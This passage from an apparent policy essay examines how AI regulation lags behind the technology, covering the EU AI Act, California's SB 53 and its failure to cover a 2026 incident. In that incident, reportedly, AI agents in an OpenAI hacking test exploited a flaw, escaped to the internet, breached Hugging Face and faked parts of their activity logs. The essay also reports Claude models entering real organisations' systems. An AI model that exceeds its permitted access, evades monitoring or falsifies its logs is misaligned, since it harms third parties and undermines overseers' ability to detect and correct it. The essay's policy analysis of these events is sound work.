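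Soft law can be revised quickly, but this is also a weakness. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0. A company can add or remove safeguards that quickly, and outsiders have no vote on the change.

Marchant has since proposed a stronger incentive in *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, an article in the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology. If states protected companies from some lawsuits for meeting a recognised standard, more companies would probably follow it, but they would also have more reason to lobby for a weak one.

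### What flexible rules cost

Rules that change make it harder to invest. A factory built to last 20 years would face reviews after 5, 10 and 15 years. If each review had a 30 per cent chance of making its equipment unlawful, the factory would have a 34 per cent chance of passing all three. Some owners would choose equipment they could replace cheaply, as Collingridge would have wanted, but others would not build at all.

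Flexible rules also give officials more discretion, which a later government can use to weaken a rule as easily as an earlier one strengthened it. Each review gives companies another chance to lobby, and they watch rules more closely than voters do.

Reviews also take staff. An agency with 60 rules and enough people to review six a year can review each rule only once every ten years, even if the law requires a review every five. Adding more review clauses would make the wait longer.

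### Which tools speed up decisions?

Several of these tools make a bad decision easier to correct without making the original decision any sooner.

| Tool | Does it shorten decision delay? | Does it make mistakes cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Only for new ways of causing a harm it already limits | Yes, because companies can change methods without a new law |
| Scheduled review | Sometimes, if a court can enforce the date | Yes, if the review happens |
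| Sunset clause | Rarely, because it applies to rules that already exist | Yes, because a bad law can simply expire |
| Delegated power | Yes, within the subjects it covers | Yes, if officials are willing to use it |
| Sandbox | Possibly, but nobody has shown it | Yes, because fewer customers are exposed |
| Measured trigger | Yes, if people agree on the measurement | Only if someone can update the threshold |
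| Soft law | Not by itself, because it isn't binding | Yes, because it is easy to revise |

Soft law could even lengthen decision delay if legislators believe that a voluntary code has solved the problem. Of these tools, only a trigger can impose a new duty without a further decision, but it works only for a danger that someone thought to measure in advance; a 1930 law on refrigerators, for example, would not have included a trigger for ozone loss.

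An enforceable review is more useful for surprises of that kind. If Britain had reviewed its 1931 asbestos rules every five years, one review would have been due in 1961, a year after the South African report on mesothelioma. Officials would still have had to act on the evidence, and in practice they were slow to do so.

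## Has AI policy kept up with AI?

Governments began writing binding rules for advanced AI before it had caused a major disaster, much sooner than they acted on steamboats or asbestos. But the rules had gaps, and some took effect before anyone could enforce them. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. In 2026, some agents got out of their tests and broke into other organisations' computers. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the best-known case, and European Union officials gained their enforcement powers only after it happened.

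The table below compares AI's capabilities at different times with the rules that existed then. For 2024 to January 2026, the measure of capability is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems try to fix bugs in real software.

| Date | What AI could do | Rules in the EU | Rules in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | GPT-3 writes plausible paragraphs with many errors | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | No binding law on advanced AI |
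| November 2022 | ChatGPT answers questions and writes short programs | Negotiations continue | No binding law on advanced AI |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o repairs 33% of the faults | The Act enters into force, with its duties still to come | A presidential order requires reports on the largest models |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 repairs 75% | Duties begin for general-purpose models, without fines | The order has gone, and states are writing their own laws |
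| January 2026 | The best models repair about 81% | No change | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI's agents use an unknown flaw to escape a test | The Commission can investigate and impose fines | No federal law, and SB 53 does not cover the escape |

The share of repaired faults more than doubled in the year between the Act's entry into force and the start of its first duties for models like these. Someone who can find and repair a software fault can often exploit one too, though the test doesn't measure danger.

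### How Europe's law took shape

The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. Software that screened job applicants would face strict duties, while a chatbot would mostly have to make clear that it was a machine. This left no obvious place for a general-purpose model, which can screen applicants, chat and do many other tasks. GPT-3 had been available since 2020, so the Commission could have known about such models, but few people outside the field had used one.

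EU member governments began discussing general-purpose AI systems in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. The final AI Act's duties for these systems took shape only in 2023, when ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users. Late that year, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers, but the other negotiators kept the duties in the law.

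The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*), but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. That was five years and three months after the Act was proposed and three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. American federal rules in GAO's sample took about four years on average, so the EU was not unusually slow, but the technology it was regulating changed faster than most.

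In July 2026 the EU also postponed most of the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. It published the change nine days before the duties were due to begin. The new dates are December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*). The main official reason was a lack of capacity. The bodies writing the technical standards had missed a 2025 deadline, so companies could not be sure how to comply. Companies had also lobbied for relief.

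The duties that the Commission proposed for employers in 2021 will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal. Duties for developers of the models the Commission overlooked took effect sooner, after little more than four years.

### State laws and federal bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, keep a way to shut them down, and hire outside auditors every year. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight members of Congress from the state called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed the bill that September and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later.

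New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives their start dates, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois audits, the first any state has required. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) covers the three main federal proposals.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Start date | What it would do or does |
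|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks in public, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | Passed | 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks in public, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Passed | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | None yet | A federal regulator, but no binding safety standards |
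| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | None yet | Federal approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Mostly after 18 months | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for some unintended harm |

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, more than two years after the agents escaped.

### How the agents got out

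People had seen smaller versions of these escapes for years. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that in 2019 a prototype from the security firm Horizon3 got past a misconfigured firewall and began scanning systems beyond its developer's home network. In September 2024 OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model described a hacking test that had failed to start. The model found a badly configured service on the test's host machine and used it to get the answer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis from the same year, *SB 1047*, mentioned the loss of control of autonomous AI systems as a reason for oversight.

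In 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the test machines could reach the outside world only through one internal service that fetched software. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in it and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they reasoned that it might have the test answers. According to a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, about 700 agents took part in the attack.

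OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach earlier. In May one of its teams saw agents going online without permission and using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after it was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

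Anthropic then checked the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The cause was simpler than at OpenAI, as the test machines had internet access by mistake and Claude had been told they had none. The earliest case dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Staff found all three cases within two days of starting to look, so the knowledge delay of about three months arose because nobody had read the records sooner.

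### Who responded, and how quickly?

State attorneys general acted first, using laws that aren't specific to AI. Thirteen days after OpenAI's disclosure, 15 states told the company that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) says the states wanted OpenAI to preserve its records and stop such tests until it could show that the tests were under control. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, 34 days after the disclosure.

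The EU's AI Office could not enforce anything before 2 August. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the first such requests on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the answers and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

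The AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests, so the exemption may apply. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the companies may still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. Officials cannot settle the question without a case, much as the Illinois court had to decide whether a railway was a kind of highway.

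OpenAI slowed its own work and delayed its Astra model, a version of which was public by November. No government has adopted a binding measure aimed specifically at such escapes, so the decision delay continues.

### Why California's law did not apply

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most kinds count only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe happens. A loss of control, for example, has to cause death or bodily injury to count. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold".

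One category, which does not require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deception of this kind. The category excludes any "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and the state could have argued that faking logs is something else. The state would also have had to show the greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

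Legislators had considered a broader law but changed it to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They narrowed the definitions of some incidents to require actual harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers.

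Newsom's office says that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and from January 2027 a state department must recommend updates every year. But that review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, so the legislature would have to notice the gap in the incident-reporting rules on its own.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. It probably would have given the state a better chance, because it required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. That would have helped in May only if OpenAI's staff had recognised what they were seeing, and a month later they still did not think an alarm was a reason to stop.

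### Was knowledge, capacity or will missing?

Companies lacked some knowledge of what their agents could do. Two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted a security specialist who thought the industry was very far from measuring what an agent could do in a real environment. Companies therefore ran tests to find out, and those tests caused the harm. But they already knew that agents sometimes left their test environments. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes an agent from the security firm Xbow that broke into a system and stole credentials about seven months earlier, after staff forgot to switch on its safeguards.

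Many legislators have little direct experience of AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who never or rarely used it, including the chairs of two Senate committees. The interviews were not a representative sample, and others use it daily. Representative Frank Pallone answered through a spokesperson that nobody needs to take heroin to know that governments should regulate it. The comparison works for deciding whether to regulate AI, but less well for defining which incidents must be reported. Ignorance does not explain the gap in SB 53, though, since legislators started with a wider definition and narrowed it. The bill for a Congressional Office of Technology would give members better advice but would not change that kind of bargaining.

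Capacity is a more serious limit at the federal level. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. The sums need not be equal, since there are many more drugs than leading AI models, but $10 million would not pay for many specialists at AI company salaries. The centre's testing is also voluntary.

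A lack of political will explains most of the American delay. OpenAI and business groups opposed SB 53 and said they preferred a national policy, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic supported the bill. Congress passed no national policy, and companies that ask for one can benefit from its absence, at least for a while. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, 24 attorneys general opposed another federal attempt to override the states, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

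Most Americans support AI rules, but few treat AI as a priority. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found similar unease after the summer's incidents. Yet hardly anyone named technology as the country's main problem at the end of 2025. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (late September 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

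Supporters and opponents of strict AI laws both put money into those elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose such laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports them. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Kornbluh thinks voters clearly told the government to step in, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, and it judged strong legislation much more likely. President Trump would still have to sign it, and he has said he opposes controls on the technology.

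### Where policy was early

The agents' escapes are a somewhat unfair test of AI policy, because people discuss them partly on account of the gap they revealed. Judging the lag from them alone would repeat the mistake of studying only cases known to have caused harm. AI regulation has also had successes that a history of the escapes would leave out.

American states have legislated quickly. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* counts more than 100 AI-related laws in 38 states in the year before SB 53, most of them about consumer protection and bias. That number contradicts the claim that legislators cannot act until decades after a technology spreads, though it is poor evidence of how well the laws work. California had a reporting system for catastrophic AI risks six months before the Hugging Face hack, while a much weaker law to protect American steamboat passengers came 22 years after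 the first deadly explosion.

Officials have also used existing law. In January 2026 California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter to Elon Musk's xAI because its chatbot was producing sexual images of people without their consent, as Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports. He acted within weeks of the images spreading. Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

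Existing law fits some harms much better than others. Making an indecent image is the same offence whoever does it. Computer crime laws mostly punish people who intend to break in, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. A court might find the company negligent, but a ruling would take years and come after the damage.

There is also a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold. California's emergency office told Mission Local that it did not want a report of every security problem at an AI company. If companies filed 1,000 reports a year and only ten were serious, officials could miss the serious ones. But a rule could require a report whenever an agent enters another organisation's system without permission. This should happen rarely enough for officials to read every report.

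Newsom also argued in his veto message that regulating only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. Smaller models can be dangerous, and Horizon3's prototype escaped with very little computing power by today's standards. But that was a reason to widen the bill rather than veto it. SB 53 also focuses on the largest models.

### How to measure the lag

Most claims about AI and lag rely on examples like these. Liu proposes measuring it instead, for embodied AI, meaning AI that controls machines such as robots. He divides the lag into three parts:

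| Lag | What it measures | Possible indicators | Why existing data fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Time until officials can reliably see where companies use the machines and with what effects | How often and how promptly companies report, and what share of uses they report | Robot counts do not show which tasks the machines took over |
| Institutional | Time from a verified sign of trouble to a substantive response | Delay before a regulatory review or retraining programme | Labour agencies track jobs and firms, while robots often replace tasks within a job |
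| Distributive | Time until help reaches affected workers and regions | Delay between a fall in wages or hours and the arrival of support | Support usually starts only after someone loses a job |

Coverage matters because a government may respond quickly to the information it has but have very little of it. If companies report only 10 per cent of their warehouse robots, the government may respond promptly to those reports but know little about the other 90 per cent.

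Liu counts the start of a formal review as a response, but not a speech or a preliminary consultation. His measure, institutional lag, therefore ends earlier than decision delay, which runs until there is a binding rule. His proposal does not cover software such as OpenAI's agents, but if it did, their institutional lag would arguably have ended after 34 days, with Alabama's subpoena. Their decision delay had passed 138 days by 6 December, and no binding rule was near.

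He also suggests triggers for action. A review might begin if robots' working hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. A warehouse where robot hours rose from 10,000 to 12,500 and worker hours fell from 40,000 to 35,000 would meet both conditions. Liu offers these thresholds only as illustrations, and companies might learn to stay just below them.

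Nobody has yet collected the data to calculate the three lags. The available figures, such as 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide in 2024, mostly describe conventional machines. Liu has therefore argued, but not shown, that governance lag is the biggest risk of embodied AI. He accepts that installation, safety certification and cost may slow the spread of robots, which would give officials more time than they had with chatbots.

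### New powers or older repairs?

Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, wants Congress to write clear duties into law and let officials act much faster. Independent testers would check models before release, as with new drugs, and a specialised agency would have its own funding. Congress would also set default rules to take effect if the agency missed a deadline, as it did for hazardous waste in 1984. Under that law, companies would lose the right to bury certain untreated wastes if the Environmental Protection Agency failed to set standards by fixed dates, so both the agency and the companies had a reason to get the standards finished.

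Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, worry that rules for a few leading AI companies would be another partial fix for an old problem. They borrow the idea of "technical debt", programmers' term for the extra work that past shortcuts create, and argue that governments build up a similar debt by stretching laws written for other purposes. Congress never dealt properly with data collection or with the power of companies that run search engines, app stores and cloud computing. AI companies now train their models on that data and reach customers through those markets.

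Their best example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners can buy, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. This was very fast for regulation, but it left no public rule that other companies could follow or a court could easily review.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that special rules for leading companies may be necessary now, and they also want a new expert agency. The two sides disagree mainly about how much Congress should try to fix at once. Kornbluh's approach is better suited to escaping agents, because neither a privacy law nor more competition between app stores would have kept them inside a test. The lack of a privacy law is much closer to the cause when a chatbot reveals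 personal details from its training data. But Congress has failed to pass a general privacy law for many years, so making AI safety rules depend on one could delay both.

Kornbluh's default rules would help only if legislators left them in place. The EU already had a default of this kind, under which duties for high-risk AI would start on 2 August 2026 whether or not the technical standards were ready. Legislators changed the date when the standards were late.
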